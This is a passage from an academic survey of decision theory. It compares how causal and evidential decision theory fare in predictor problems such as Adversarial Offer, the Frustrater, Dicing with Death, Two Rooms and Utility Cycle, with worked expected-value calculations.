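The buyer's box is empty whenever the forecast was right, so a purchase brings in $3 only a quarter of the time. Its V is 0.25 × $3 − $1 = −$0.25, so an evidentialist buys nothing. The seller makes an average of 25 cents per sale.

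### Why one box always looks worth buying

To find U, let p1, p2 and p0 be the buyer's probabilities, before choosing, that the forecast was B1, B2 or neither. B1 is full unless the forecast was B1, so it is full with probability p0 + p2. Likewise, B2 is full with probability p0 + p1. Since p0 + p1 + p2 = 1, these two probabilities add up to 1 + p0, which is at least 1.

The probabilities that each box holds $3 add up to at least 1, so at least one box has a 50 per cent chance or better of holding $3. Buying that box has a U of at least 0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50. Walking away has a U of zero, so orthodox CDT recommends buying a box.

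For example, suppose a buyer thinks it 60 per cent likely that the seller forecast B1, 30 per cent likely that she forecast B2 and 10 per cent likely that she forecast neither. Then B1 has a U of 0.4 × 3 − 1 = $0.20 and B2 has a U of 0.7 × 3 − 1 = $1.10, so the buyer takes B2. Taking it gives the buyer new evidence that the seller forecast B2, and the buyer now values the box at 75 cents, as the seller does. A causalist buyer can foresee that this disagreement with the seller will end once the deal is made.

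The causalists' usual reply, that they had less money available to them, does not explain this loss. Someone who buys B1 could have broken even by buying nothing, and could usually have made $2 by buying B2 instead, because it held $3. Evidentialists also pass up a profit, since people who walk away usually leave two full boxes behind, but they keep the money they brought, while causalists lose some of theirs on average.

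Causalists also cannot defend the purchase as they defend two-boxing, because neither purchase causally dominates walking away. Buying B1 is worse than walking away if the seller predicted B1, and buying B2 is worse if she predicted B2. One could consistently take both of Newcomb's boxes and refuse both of the seller's, and many of the replies below try to find a theory that does so.

### A thousand purchases

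If the buyer faces the offer 1,000 times, with a fresh forecast each time and no purchase affecting any later forecast, they lose about $250. Learning from earlier rounds doesn't prevent this. Suppose they have bought B1 in every round so far and found it empty three times out of four. They now give B1 a U of −$0.25. But their records also show that B2 was full in at least three rounds out of four, which makes its U at least $1.25. So they switch to B2, but the seller, whose forecasts are still as accurate, has probably foreseen the switch and left B2 empty.

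Longer records do not help either. They show that the boxes the buyer took were full only a quarter of the time, but that frequency is used to calculate V. U depends on how often each box was full, whether or not the buyer took it. In any record, at least one box must have been full at least half the time, because the seller never leaves both empty. The bound of 50 cents holds for every assignment of probabilities, including one based on a long record of losses.

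*Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) describes a starker game, in which the predictor puts a $1 debt in the box it expects the player to pick and a $3 prize in the other. According to the paper, a player who follows CDT will keep playing despite losing every round. This is correct if agreeing to play and picking a box are a single choice, because the U of the two boxes adds up to $2, so at least one box must have a U of $1 or more. If the player agrees first and picks later, a causalist who knows their own habits expects to lose $1 and declines to play.

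The seller can profit with much less than 75 per cent accuracy. Suppose her forecasts are right with probability 1/2 + e, and she puts x dollars instead of $3 in each box she expects the buyer to leave. At least one box then has a U of x/2 − 1 or more, which is positive if x is above 2. Her average gain per sale is 1 − (1/2 − e)x, which is positive if x is below 2/(1 − 2e). Whenever e is above zero, she can choose an x between these limits. At 55 per cent accuracy, the limits are $2 and about $2.22. If she uses $2.10, the causalist expects to gain at least 5 cents from one of the boxes, and she makes an average of $1 − 0.45 × $2.10 = $0.055 per sale.

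### Predictable buyers and coin tosses

A causalist might object that nobody could predict them well enough for this to work. That protects them only if nobody can do better than a seller who leaves one box empty at random, who would be right about half of all purchases. How predictable people are is an empirical question, but Oesterheld and Conitzer point out that some agents could not avoid being predicted. If the buyer is a deterministic computer program, a seller who has its source code can run it and see what it buys. Someone who insists that causalists are unpredictable would have to say that no such program can follow CDT.

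A better version of this objection concerns buyers who change their minds while deliberating. Neal's condition that deliberating should not change the player's view of the predictor's accuracy is easy to accept when deliberation leads steadily to one act. In Adversarial Offer, however, the buyer may switch between the boxes several times, and a seller who predicts from general habits might foresee the first inclination but not the third. A buyer who believes this could reasonably put the seller's accuracy at 50 per cent, which would make the offer a good one. To keep her advantage, the seller must be able to follow the buyer's reasoning to its end. Neal argues that a related two-stage problem, Newcomb insurance, could arise only by fantastic means, such as a predictor who simulates the player's thoughts.

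If the buyer has a coin whose outcome the seller cannot predict, they can toss it to choose a box. This earns 50 cents on average if one box is empty and $2 if both are full, so it beats walking away whatever the seller predicted. But orthodox CDT never requires tossing. The U of tossing is the average of the U of B1 and the U of B2, so it cannot exceed the higher of the two. An orthodox causalist is willing to toss only when the boxes are exactly tied, and one who settles ties alphabetically will buy B1 and lose money. The seller may also be able to break the tie by always adding a cent to B1.

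She can also penalise tossing the coin. If she leaves both boxes empty whenever she expects a toss, a buyer who suspects this will think both are probably empty and walk away. It works better if she can watch the buyer and empty the boxes when she sees a coin. Tossing then causes the loss, so its U is about −$1, and the causalist goes back to choosing without the coin. She could also offset the buyer's suspicions by putting more money in the boxes she fills. If the buyer thinks it 50 per cent likely that both are empty, one of them must still be at least 25 per cent likely to be full, and it will look worth buying if a full box holds more than $4. She profits as long as few enough of the boxes she sells are full.

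Some causalists may feel that a game with such penalties doesn't test a theory of choice. Oesterheld and Conitzer see no reason why detecting a coin toss should be less realistic than predicting a choice. They also doubt that causalists can dismiss the scenario as irrelevant, because it closely resembles Newcomb's problem, which is supposed to show CDT at its best.

### Choices that undermine themselves

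None of the three options in Adversarial Offer is ratifiable, because a buyer who is sure of choosing any one of them would prefer another. A buyer sure of taking B1 should think that B1 is probably empty and B2 is probably full, and so would prefer B2. For the same reason, a buyer sure of taking B2 would prefer B1. A buyer sure of walking away should think that both boxes are probably full, and so would prefer to buy one.

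Causalists who forbid unratifiable acts must therefore forbid all three options, including walking away. Those who fall back on U when nothing is ratifiable buy a box and lose on average. Both groups do better if they can choose between the boxes with a coin toss the seller can't predict, because doing so is ratifiable and profitable. But if the seller leaves both boxes empty when she expects a toss, a buyer who is sure he will toss the coin would rather walk away, so again nothing is ratifiable.

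Schwarz, in *More troublesome sequential choices*, thinks the mistake is to judge the options by the probabilities the buyer had before deliberating. On his preferred version of CDT, an act must have the highest U at the moment of choice. The buyer's leanings are evidence about the forecast, so a buyer who leans towards B1 should revise their probabilities and find B2 more attractive. The buyer keeps revising until they are evenly torn between the boxes and sure that they will buy one. Schwarz advises them to stay undecided. Something other than reasoning will then break the tie, and if the seller cannot foresee how, the buyer gains 50 cents on average while the evidentialist gets nothing.

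This stops working if she can foresee how the tie will break. Being torn between the boxes then has an expected payoff of −25 cents, and she can find an option that looks better. No choice or state of indecision is stable. Schwarz thinks that walking away is still intuitively better than buying, but he could understand someone who said that the norms of rationality don't settle what to do here. His defence therefore depends on how the tie breaks. Even if people have no idea why they reached for the left-hand box, someone else might have been able to predict it. A program that settles ties by a fixed rule is no harder to predict than one that never has ties.

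Revising one's probabilities during deliberation helps more when the options are unequal. In an example from Andy Egan, Paul can press a button that kills all psychopaths. He would like to live in a world without them, but he believes that almost nobody except a psychopath would press it. Solomon (2025), in *Risk-averse Causalists aren't so easily frustrated*, gives a world without psychopaths a value of 100, Paul's death −1,000 and not pressing 0. Paul thinks he is 90 per cent likely to be a psychopath if he presses and 5 per cent likely if he doesn't. If he starts out 95 per cent sure that he is not one, the U of pressing is 0.95 × 100 − 0.05 × 1,000 = 45, although its V is −890. But the more he leans towards pressing, the more likely he thinks he is to be a psychopath, and he ends up only about 5 per cent likely to press. In Adversarial Offer, by contrast, deliberation leads the buyer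 away from the safe option.

### Planning for the worst

Another repair drops the assumption that the buyer has a single probability for each forecast. Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest that the buyer might consider several sets of probabilities, including one on which B1 is probably empty and one on which B2 is, and judge each option by the set that is worst for it. If the lowest probability that each box contains money is 25 per cent, each purchase is worth −$0.25 by this standard, and the buyer buys neither box. This buyer still takes both of Newcomb's boxes, since two-boxing is better on every set of probabilities.

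Unlike the orthodox causalist, this buyer also has a reason to toss a coin. Whichever set of probabilities the buyer uses, a toss that the seller cannot foresee is worth at least 50 cents.

A buyer who follows the rule of judging options by their worst case refuses to pay $1 for either box, despite knowing that at least one holds $3. Some philosophers think a rational agent should always accept at least one of two bets when one of them must win. The rule also makes people turn down good bets in ordinary life, where nobody is trying to outguess them. A causalist who adopts the rule only for this offer needs to explain why it applies here and not elsewhere.

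### The Frustrater

Spencer and Wells, who defend taking both of Newcomb's boxes, present a related case against CDT that they call the Frustrater. A player may take box A, box B or an envelope containing $40. If a reliable predictor forecast that the player would take one of the boxes, that box is empty and the other contains $100. If the predictor forecast the envelope, each box contains $50.

Suppose the predictor is right 90 per cent of the time and its errors fall equally on the other two options. Box A then has a V of 0.05 × 100 + 0.05 × 50 = $7.50, far below the $40 in the envelope. But the boxes always contain $100 between them, and Spencer shows in *An argument against causal decision theory* that their U must also add up to 100. At least one box therefore has a U of 50 or more, so the envelope never has the highest U.

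People who take a box get less than they could have, but they do not lose their own money. If a box cost $40 and they could keep the money by declining, the Frustrater would be much like Adversarial Offer. Spencer also uses the case in an argument that adds an earlier choice between two rooms. That argument belongs with the cases of guaranteed loss.

Solomon suspects that the envelope appeals to us because it is safe, and that causalists can explain this without giving up CDT. The explanation relies on Lara Buchak's theory, which lets people give less weight to the chance of doing better than the worst outcome. An option's value is its worst outcome plus each possible improvement, weighted by a function of the probability of getting at least that much. A cautious person might square the probability. Suppose such a player thinks it 50 per cent likely that the predictor forecast the envelope,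 and 25 per cent likely for each box. Box A then has a 75 per cent chance of containing at least $50 and a 25 per cent chance of containing $100. Its risk-weighted value is 50 × 0.75² + 50 × 0.25² = 31.25, so the player takes the envelope.

A player who is sure enough that the predictor expected them to take the envelope will still prefer a box, because each box then almost certainly contains $50. Solomon therefore claims only that taking the envelope can be rational. If the predictor is right 90 per cent of the time, a cautious player who keeps revising their probabilities ends up about 85 per cent likely to take the envelope, while an ordinary causalist who does the same ends up certain not to take it. Causalists who think such caution is irrational can say that the intuition in favour of the envelope is irrational too.

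Caution does not protect the player if the boxes hold more money. In *Newcomb, Frustrated*, Borchert and Spencer double the money in the boxes to $200 and keep $40 in the envelope. Someone who squares probabilities will then always value at least one box at $50 or more and take it, even though a reliable predictor has probably left it empty. The same can happen in Adversarial Offer. If the seller is right 90 per cent of the time and puts $6 in each box she expects the buyer to leave, the cautious buyer values at least one box at 6 × 0.5² − 1 = $0.50 or more after paying for it, while the seller makes 1 − 0.1 × 6 = 40 cents per sale on average. The seller needs to be more accurate to profit from a cautious buyer, but a good enough predictor still can.

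Gallow's version of CDT also switches from the envelope to a box when the money in the boxes is doubled. With the original amounts and a perfect predictor, a player who takes a box gets $40 less than the envelope holds, and a player who takes the envelope gets $10 less than either box holds. Gallow's version recommends the envelope because its shortfall is smaller. Doubling the money in the boxes raises the envelope's shortfall to $60, so a box now has the smaller shortfall. Borchert and Spencer find this switch hard to accept, because the predictor frustrates box-takers just as effectively as before.

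Gallow's comparison avoids the trap in the original Frustrater but still favours buying in Adversarial Offer. Suppose the seller's wrong forecasts are split equally between the other two options. On average, a buyer who takes B1 then does 25 cents worse than they would by walking away, while someone who walks away does about $1.63 worse than they would by buying B1, because both boxes are probably full.

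Borchert and Spencer also show that no average of U and V gives both intuitive verdicts. They start from the doubled game and add the option of paying $20 for the envelope. A second predictor adds $40 to the envelope and to each box if it forecast that the player would pay. If two-boxing is right in Newcomb's problem and the envelope is right in the Frustrater, it seems the player should take the envelope without paying. With perfect predictors, paying has a V of 60, the free envelope 40 and each box 0. But the free envelope always has a U 20 higher than paying, and at least one box has a U at least 60 higher than the free envelope. The free envelope therefore never comes first, because any average that gives V more than half the weight ranks paying above it, and any other average ranks a box above it.

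### Paying for a coin

Ahmed's *Dicing with Death* (2014) asks whether causalists would pay to become unpredictable. It builds on a story that Gibbard and Harper used. Death tells a traveller in Damascus that he is coming for them tomorrow. Death has already decided whether to wait in Damascus or Aleppo, based on an almost perfect forecast of where the traveller will be, and the traveller will survive only in the other city. For a small fee, the traveller can toss a coin to choose the city. Death may foresee that they will toss the coin, but not how it will land.

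*Cheating Death in Damascus* (Soares and Levinstein 2017) values the traveller's life at $1,000 and sets the coin's price at $1. If Death's forecasts are perfect, V is 0 for choosing either city without the coin and 499 for using the coin. But the U of going to Aleppo is 1,000 times the probability that Death is in Damascus, and the U of staying in Damascus is 1,000 times the probability that he is in Aleppo. These add up to 1,000, so at least one is 500 or more. The coin has a U of 499 whatever the traveller believes, so an orthodox causalist refuses it, and would do so at any price above zero.

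Lu (2018), in *On Dicing with Death*, accepts this calculation but doubts that it counts against CDT. A causalist traveller who keeps revising their probabilities ends up evenly torn between the cities, with no intention of buying the coin. Since the traveller cannot say where they will go, Lu asks how Death could know. If Death extrapolates from past behaviour, he has no comparable record to use, since nobody has been in this situation often. If he simulates the traveller's reasoning, the simulation ends in the same indecision. And if Death cannot foresee how the tie will break, the traveller's own choice is already as unpredictable as a coin toss, so they have no need to buy the coin.

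A commentary by Schwarz, also called *Dicing with death*, sorts the possibilities by what Death can foresee. If survival is worth 10, the average payoffs are as follows, on the assumption that causalists stay torn between the cities:

| Death can foresee | Causalist | Evidentialist |
|---|---|---|
| Neither the coin nor how the tie breaks | 5 | 5 minus the fee |
| Only the coin | 5 | 0 |
| Only how the tie breaks | 0 | 5 minus the fee |
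| Both | 0 | 0 |

Ahmed's argument needs the third row. Lu thinks this row makes little sense, but for a reason that seems weak. The traveller may be unable to foresee their own choice only because they know too little about what goes on in their head. Soares and Levinstein call such a process pseudo-random. It looks like a coin toss to the traveller, but Death knows how it will come out. Someone who had copied the traveller's brain, including how it breaks ties, might be able to foresee the choice but not the toss of a truly random coin.

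Schwarz answers that a causalist would not stay undecided in the third row. A traveller who knows that Death has foreseen how the tie will break is sure to die by staying undecided, so any definite choice looks better. But each definite choice is unstable, because settling on it gives the traveller a reason to change it. This includes buying the coin. A traveller sure of using it should think Death equally likely to be in either city, and could go straight to Aleppo with the same chance of survival and save the fee. Schwarz suggests that CDT may give no recommendation in this case, or may need an extra rule for choosing among unstable options. If the rule is to pick the option with the best prospects supposing one has settled on it, the traveller buys the coin.

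Schwarz makes the causalist's reluctance easier to understand by supposing that the traveller must give up more for the coin, namely both arms. Once the traveller is fairly sure they will use the coin, going straight to Aleppo seems to offer the same chance of survival with their arms intact. But travellers who act on this thought find Death waiting in Aleppo.

Lu also argues from two penalty kicks. In both, the goalkeeper saves 99 per cent of shots, and the kicker has a gadget that randomises the direction of the kick but leaves a small scar. The first goalkeeper reads the kicker's movements just before the ball leaves the ground. CDT recommends using the gadget at the last moment, which deprives him of that information. The second goalkeeper decides which way to dive when the kicker walks onto the pitch, and then shuts his eyes. Lu thinks the gadget would be pointless against him, and that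 people want Death's coin only because they mistake Death for the first goalkeeper.

The second kick represents the causalist's position fairly, but it won't persuade anyone who rejects it. If the goalkeeper saves 99 per cent of ordinary kicks with his eyes shut, kickers who use the gadget will score about half the time and the rest once in a hundred attempts. People who don't find the gadget appealing may not believe the 99 per cent figure. Lu concedes that causalists will do badly if the story is coherent and they cannot randomise for free, but blames the situation rather than the theory.

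Risk aversion does not help the traveller. Solomon points out that the coin, unlike the envelope, is not a safe option, because it carries the same risk of death as the cities seem to carry at the end of deliberation. Gallow's version does better because its comparison favours the coin. A traveller who goes to Aleppo does $499 worse than they would have with the coin, while one who buys the coin does only $1 worse on average than if they had gone straight to Aleppo.

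Soares and Levinstein allow that some version of CDT might buy the coin, and add a case that no standard version can handle. The traveller can pay $1,001 to climb Mount Olympus, where anyone who dies gets a conversation with the gods worth $1,501. Dying there is therefore worth $500, and surviving there is worth −$1. Both cities are better than Olympus wherever Death is, so a causalist goes to one of them, dies and gets nothing, while an evidentialist climbs the mountain and gets $500. But this is Newcomb's problem again. The causalist gets less than the evidentialist but loses nothing, and can reply that Death was not on Olympus, so climbing would have left them with −$1.

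### Which versions lose

The versions of CDT differ most clearly when the agent is fully predictable. In the table, the buyer has no coin to toss, and the seller can predict, with some risk of error, how any tie will break. The traveller can buy a coin for $1, and Death can predict everything except how it lands.

| Version of CDT | Adversarial Offer | Dicing with Death |
|---|---|---|
| Orthodox | Buys a box | Refuses the coin |
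| Ratifiable acts only | Permits nothing | Permits nothing |
| Ratifiable acts if there are any, otherwise the highest U | Buys a box | Refuses the coin |
| Gallow's | Buys a box | Buys the coin |
| Worst case over several sets of probabilities | Walks away | Buys the coin |
| Risk-weighted, with squared probabilities | Depends on the buyer's beliefs | Refuses the coin |

Only the worst-case version gives the intuitive answer in both problems, and to do so it abandons the standard method of weighing outcomes by a single set of probabilities. The versions that rely on stability or indecision do well, and even beat EDT in Adversarial Offer, if the agent can randomise without anyone foreseeing the result or penalising the attempt. Otherwise, they either recommend buying the box or recommend nothing.

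Orthodox causalists can still say that the purchase was rational given their beliefs at the time. That is harder to maintain if they know about the offer a day in advance, because they will then expect to lose money on it and will pay a fee to stop the seller from making it.

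## Guaranteed losses across two choices

In Oesterheld and Conitzer's extended problem, Adversarial Offer with Opt-Out, the seller makes her forecast on Sunday and plans to bring the two boxes on Tuesday. On Monday, she offers to stay away if the buyer pays her 20 cents. She has not tried to forecast the buyer's answer to this offer, and the buyer cannot commit on Monday to what they will do on Tuesday.

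A buyer who pays on Monday loses 20 cents, and the game ends. A buyer who refuses goes on to Tuesday and can buy B1, B2 or neither, on the same terms as before. Refusing on Monday and buying nothing on Tuesday costs nothing, whatever the seller predicted, but an orthodox causalist still pays the 20 cents.

### Paying on Monday to avoid Tuesday

On Monday, the causalist predicts that they will buy a box on Tuesday, because at least one box will then have a U of 50 cents or more, though they may not yet know which. But they are not choosing the purchase yet, so they treat it like any other uncertain event and value it by what usually happens when they buy a box. They therefore expect to lose 25 cents on it, as the seller also expects them to, and pay 20 cents to avoid that loss.

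The blog post *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory (EDC, ch.s 7 and 8)*, a commentary on Ahmed's 2014 book, defends this way of treating later acts on the grounds that people directly control only their present choice, and so should think of their future acts as they would somebody else's.

The buyer is certain to lose 20 cents, so the loss no longer depends on which probabilities one thinks belong in an expectation. It also doesn't require a perfect predictor. Oesterheld and Conitzer put the extra choice before the sale because a buyer could foresee and avoid the loss if it came afterwards. In that simpler scheme, the seller would let the buyer cancel the sale for a small fee. The buyer would want to cancel, because a box they have just chosen is worth only 75 cents to them. A buyer who foresaw this would not buy a box, since they would only lose the fee.

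Some philosophers would not call this a Dutch book because they think a bookmaker mustn't know more than the person betting. Here the seller does know more, since she filled the boxes. To remove this advantage, an outside predictor could fill the boxes and give them to the seller, who could sell them without looking inside.

The buyer loses money on Monday because of what they would do on Tuesday. An evidentialist who knew they would become a causalist overnight would also pay the 20 cents, while a causalist who knew they would become an evidentialist would refuse, because they would expect to buy nothing. Paying 20 cents is reasonable for someone who would otherwise buy a box, since the purchase would lose them 25 cents on average. The seller would gain that 25 cents, so she hopes a causalist will refuse on Monday.

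Causalists might reply that a change of mind between two choices is not always a fault. In Newcomb's problem, they would pay to commit to taking one box before the predictor examines them, but they take both boxes afterwards. When both boxes are transparent, evidentialists would pay to commit to leaving the $1,000 before they look, but they take it after looking. Oesterheld and Conitzer find both changes easy to defend, because something happens in between. The causalist loses the power to influence the forecast, and the evidentialist sees the contents, after which the choice is no longer evidence about them. Nothing like this happens between Monday and Tuesday. The seller has already made her forecast by Monday and tells the buyer nothing new about the boxes before Tuesday, so the only difference is that the buyer's second purchase is now a present choice instead of a future one.

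Schwarz denies that CDT recommends the purchase. In his version, the buyer stays undecided between the boxes, which is profitable if the seller cannot foresee how the indecision will end. The buyer then has no reason to pay on Monday. If the seller can foresee it, neither a choice nor indecision is stable. In *Decision problems without equilibria*, Schwarz admits that he is not sure what to say about such cases. If the norms of rationality don't settle what to do on Tuesday, a buyer who for some reason expects to buy a box should pay the 20 cents. But CDT would not have endorsed the purchase, so it would not have endorsed both of the choices that together guarantee a loss.

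This answers the charge that CDT recommends losing money, at least for causalists who accept Schwarz's version. But it gives the buyer no advice on Tuesday, even though one of the three options is obviously safe. A buyer who cannot count on their theory to recommend declining the offer may still have good reason to pay on Monday.

Oesterheld and Conitzer consider another repair, which they call policy-CDT. On Tuesday the buyer follows the policy they would have committed to on Monday if they could. The four policies are to pay, refuse and buy B1, refuse and buy B2, or refuse both offers. Whatever the seller forecast, refusing both is 20 cents better than paying, so policy-CDT never recommends paying. But the policy with the highest U still buys one of the boxes, so the buyer loses 25 cents on average instead of a certain 20 cents.

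The repair also makes irrelevant choices matter. Suppose someone decides on Thursday whether to eat a peppermint, a predictor scans their brain on Friday, and they face Newcomb's boxes on Saturday. On Thursday they could still have influenced the scan, so they would have committed then to taking one box, and under policy-CDT they should do so on Saturday. If they had no decision to make on Thursday, they should take both. Most causalists would not accept that having a choice about a peppermint could make this difference. It is also unclear how policy-CDT applies if the buyer's wife, who shares his beliefs and bank account, answers the seller on Monday.

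### Thirty-five dollars or a room with forty

Spencer gets a similar result from a case without a seller. In Two Rooms, an agent must enter one of two rooms. In Room 1 they receive $35. In Room 2 they face the Frustrater, with its $40 envelope and two boxes that hold $100 between them. They may take the envelope or one box, and a box is empty if the predictor expected them to take it. The predictor forecasts what the agent would take if they entered Room 2.

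Spencer says that a decision *guarantees* a sum if the agent knows of a particular option that would yield it, and *forces* a sum if the agent knows that every option would yield it. His Guaranteed Principle is that a rational agent always strictly prefers a decision that guarantees some sum to one that forces a smaller sum. Room 2 guarantees $40 and Room 1 forces $35, so a rational agent should prefer Room 2.

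The argument for the principle starts with a room that contains only the $40 envelope, which is clearly better than $35. Room 2 is the same room with two boxes added, and a rational agent never prefers to have fewer options. Room 2 is therefore at least as good as the room with only the envelope, and so better than Room 1.

People who cannot trust themselves may have good reason to want fewer options. Spencer imagines having a brain lesion that makes him pick the worst option whenever he faces a certain kind of choice. In that case, he should take a smaller sum that he cannot lose by choosing badly. He therefore restricts the principle to ideally rational agents, who are certain that they will choose well later. If CDT is true, an ideally rational agent is certain to follow it and should have no reason to avoid Room 2.

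But they do, because they know that they will leave the envelope and take a box. Suppose that before entering either room they think it 40 per cent likely that box A holds all $100, 40 per cent likely that box B does, and 20 per cent likely that each box holds $50. They respect the predictor, so if one box holds all the money, they give themselves only a 20 per cent chance of picking it. Entering Room 2 then has a U of

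0.4 × (0.2 × 100) + 0.4 × (0.2 × 100) + 0.2 × 50 = 26.

That is less than 35, so a causalist goes into Room 1. If the predictor is almost perfect, Room 2 is worth almost nothing. But an agent already in front of the boxes, with the same opinion about their contents, would assign each a U of 0.4 × 100 + 0.2 × 50 = 50. Solomon explains that CDT values a present option using the unconditional probabilities of the states, but a possible future act using their probabilities given that act. The buyer's valuation of a box changed between Monday and Tuesday for the same reason.

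A different way of calculating U weakens the result but doesn't eliminate it. Suppose an agent who is going to enter Room 1 may assume that, had they entered Room 2, they would have been equally likely to take either box. With an almost perfect predictor, the value of Room 2 then falls from about 50 to about 0 as the agent becomes surer of entering it. When they are about 30 per cent likely to enter it, both rooms are worth 35. Spencer points out that indifference between the rooms still violates the principle, which requires a strict preference.

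Like Oesterheld and Conitzer, Spencer places the mistake in the later choice. Causalists who enter Room 2 usually leave with nothing, so $35 is a good deal for them. He instead thinks it is irrational to be someone who would take a box.

He does not think every sure loss over two choices is irrational. Sometimes the agent's earlier and later selves have different beliefs, and each does the best they can given those beliefs, like the players in a prisoner's dilemma. This defense does not apply to Two Rooms. If the agent thinks either box equally likely to hold the $100, then both selves assign a U of 50 to entering Room 2 and taking a box, 40 to entering it and taking the envelope, and 35 to Room 1. They agree that every sequence through Room 2 is better than Room 1, but the causalist still does not enter Room 2. *Frustration and Delay* describes a related game show in which CDT advises a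 contestant to decline a free $1,000, although the contestant can foresee ending up $1,000 poorer as a result.

The simplest way out for a causalist is to take the envelope. Solomon's risk-averse causalist may take it, so they can count on $40 in Room 2 and therefore enter it. Causalists who think that kind of caution is irrational need another answer. They can hardly attribute the feeling that Room 1 is the wrong choice to caution, since the $40 in the envelope is as safe as the $35 in Room 1. Caution also stops helping if the boxes hold $200 between them. A risk-averse causalist who squares probabilities then takes a box, which returns only $15 on average if the predictor is right 90 per cent of the time. They foresee this and choose the $35.

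### Choosing a whole plan at the door

Spencer notes that the conflict would disappear if the agent could choose a whole sequence at once. "Enter Room 2 and take box A" would then be an option with a U of 50, compared with 35 in Room 1. But he denies that the agent has such options, because someone standing outside the rooms can enter one or the other but cannot yet take a box.

Solomon mentions that an agent might stay out of Room 1 by following a plan-based version of CDT, which Gerard Rothfus proposed in 2022. In Rothfus's version, the agent values future acts in the same way as present ones. Outside the rooms, they value taking a box as they would if they were already choosing between the boxes, so they rate Room 2 above Room 1, as the Guaranteed Principle requires.

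This may not be much of an improvement. If the predictor is right 90 per cent of the time, an agent who carries out the plan and takes a box receives $7.50 on average, whereas an ordinary causalist would have had $35. Spencer's principle describes agents who can trust their later choices, but an agent can also satisfy it by overlooking evidence that those choices will turn out badly. Rothfus himself showed that the repair is not enough in general, because in other problems agents who value present and future acts in the same way still violate the principle.

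Valuing plans can also go wrong when the agent's later choice would turn out well. Schwarz's *A plan you shouldn't follow (even if you think you will)* describes two doors. Behind the left door is a transparent box containing $7. Behind the right door are a black box and a white box, and a psychologist has put $10 in whichever one she thinks the agent would take if they went in. The agent expects to go left and has no idea which box they would take on the right. Each box is as likely to be empty as full, so the plan of going right and taking the black box has a U of $5, as does the plan of going right and taking the white one. The plan with the highest U is to go left for $7. But if the agent went right and took a box, they would almost certainly find $10 in it.

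Schwarz suggests allowing plans that leave some things open, such as going right without deciding on a box. That plan is worth about $10, more than the alternatives. But its value depends on predicting what the agent would do next, and ordinary causalists already value future acts that way.

### Three boxes and a $60 fee

The versions of CDT that avoid these losses do so by changing what the agent does in the later choice. Gallow offers a case in which they all agree about the later choice. In Utility Cycle, a player takes one of three boxes. One is empty, one contains $100 and one contains a bill for $100. Which is which depends on a forecast:

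| | Forecast was A | Forecast was B | Forecast was C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take A | $0 | −$100 | +$100 |
| Take B | +$100 | $0 | −$100 |
| Take C | −$100 | +$100 | $0 |

Whichever box the player takes, there is an 80 per cent chance that the predictor forecast it and a 10 per cent chance of each of the other forecasts.

Suppose first that box C is not available, and let a be the player's probability of taking A. The predictor may still have wrongly forecast C, so that forecast has a probability of 0.1. The probability that the forecast was A is 0.1 + 0.7a, and the probability that it was B is 0.8 − 0.7a. Then

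U(A) = −100 × (0.8 − 0.7a) + 100 × 0.1 = 70a − 70

U(B) = 100 × (0.1 + 0.7a) − 100 × 0.1 = 70a.

B is 70 better than A, whatever the player expects to do. Because the three boxes are symmetrical, C is 70 better than B when only those two are on offer, and A is 70 better than C. A causalist's preferences between pairs of boxes are therefore cyclic.

Now suppose the player names a box and an assistant will fetch it. Before leaving, the assistant offers to bring the next box instead for $60 (B instead of A, C instead of B, or A instead of C). The player can no longer choose the third box. The player knew about this offer from the start, and the forecast was about the box they would end up with.

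For someone who named A, keeping it has U = 70a − 70, while paying and receiving B has U = 70a − 60. Paying is better by 10 whatever the value of a, so a causalist pays. The same calculation applies to B and C, and foreseeing the offer does not help, because every box has a next one. The result is the same under all three main versions of CDT. Paying ranks above keeping throughout deliberation, so paying is ratifiable and keeping is not, and Gallow's own version also recommends paying.

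The box the causalist ends up with is worth 0.8 × 0 + 0.1 × 100 − 0.1 × 100 = 0 on average, so after the fee they lose an average of $60 a round. An evidentialist calculates a V of 0 for keeping the first box and −60 for swapping, so they keep the first box and break even on average. Over a thousand rounds, the causalist loses about $60,000. With a perfect predictor, the causalist would lose exactly $60 every round.

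Gallow also shows that causalists will pay to have the same options presented in a different order. Suppose a causalist can first take A or leave it, and if they leave it, they choose between B and C. They know they would choose C over B, so their first choice is in effect between A and C, and they take A. If they are instead offered B first, with A and C to follow, they know they would choose A over C, so their first choice is in effect between B and A, and they take B. Since B is worth 70 more to them than A, they will pay $60 to be offered B first. But they could have refused to pay, turned down A and taken B for free.

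### Who gets the worse boxes?

In Newcomb's problem, causalists explain their lower winnings by saying that one-boxers had more money in front of them. Gallow thinks they cannot explain their losses in Utility Cycle this way. Causalists and evidentialists both face one empty box, one prize of $100 and one bill for $100. A player who was indifferent between A and B would never pay to switch, and would do better than the causalist with the same boxes.

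Schwarz disagrees, because the boxes in the two groups contain different things by the time the assistant makes the offer. If the predictor is perfect, a causalist who named A and will swap it for B has named a box with a $100 bill in it, and can exchange it for an empty one. An evidentialist who named A and will keep it has named an empty box, and could exchange it for one containing $100. With Gallow's 80 per cent predictor, the averages are:

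| | Contents of the box they named | Contents of the next box | If they keep | If they swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causalists | −$70 | $0 | −$70 | −$60 |
| Evidentialists | $0 | +$70 | $0 | +$10 |

Swapping is $10 better in both rows, just as box M was always $10 better than box L in the small version of Newcomb's problem. The evidentialists end up richer because they had better boxes to choose from at this stage. Schwarz adds that the causalists did not bring this on themselves by naming a bad box, because the predictor foresaw which box they would name and put the bill there.

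This is a good defence of paying the $60 once the assistant has made the offer, but it works less well for the two choices together. Two-boxers in Newcomb's problem take all the money available to them, whereas a causalist who names A and pays for B could have named B and kept the $60. Schwarz concedes that, strictly speaking, causalists have no worse options than evidentialists when they name a box, so he can say only that the setup puts them at a disadvantage in a subtler way than Newcomb's problem does.

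The case also requires a predictor who can foresee an arbitrary pick. In a 2021 exchange with Gallow under his own post, *More on dynamic consistency in CDT*, Schwarz points out that a causalist has no reason to prefer one box to another at the start, so they should stay undecided or choose at random. If the predictor cannot foresee the result, all three forecasts are equally likely whichever box the player names. The next box is then worth no more on average than the one they have, so paying $60 for it would be foolish, and the causalist breaks even.

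Gallow rules this out by stipulating that the predictor is 80 per cent reliable however the player arrives at a choice. He observes in the same exchange that, given this stipulation, a causalist cannot carry out any plan that is acceptable at the start. There are six plans, since the player can name any of three boxes and then either keep it or swap it. Each of the three swapping plans is $60 worse than naming the final box at once, so a causalist choosing among plans would choose to keep. But when the assistant offers the swap, CDT requires the causalist to accept it.

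### When an extra option changes a choice

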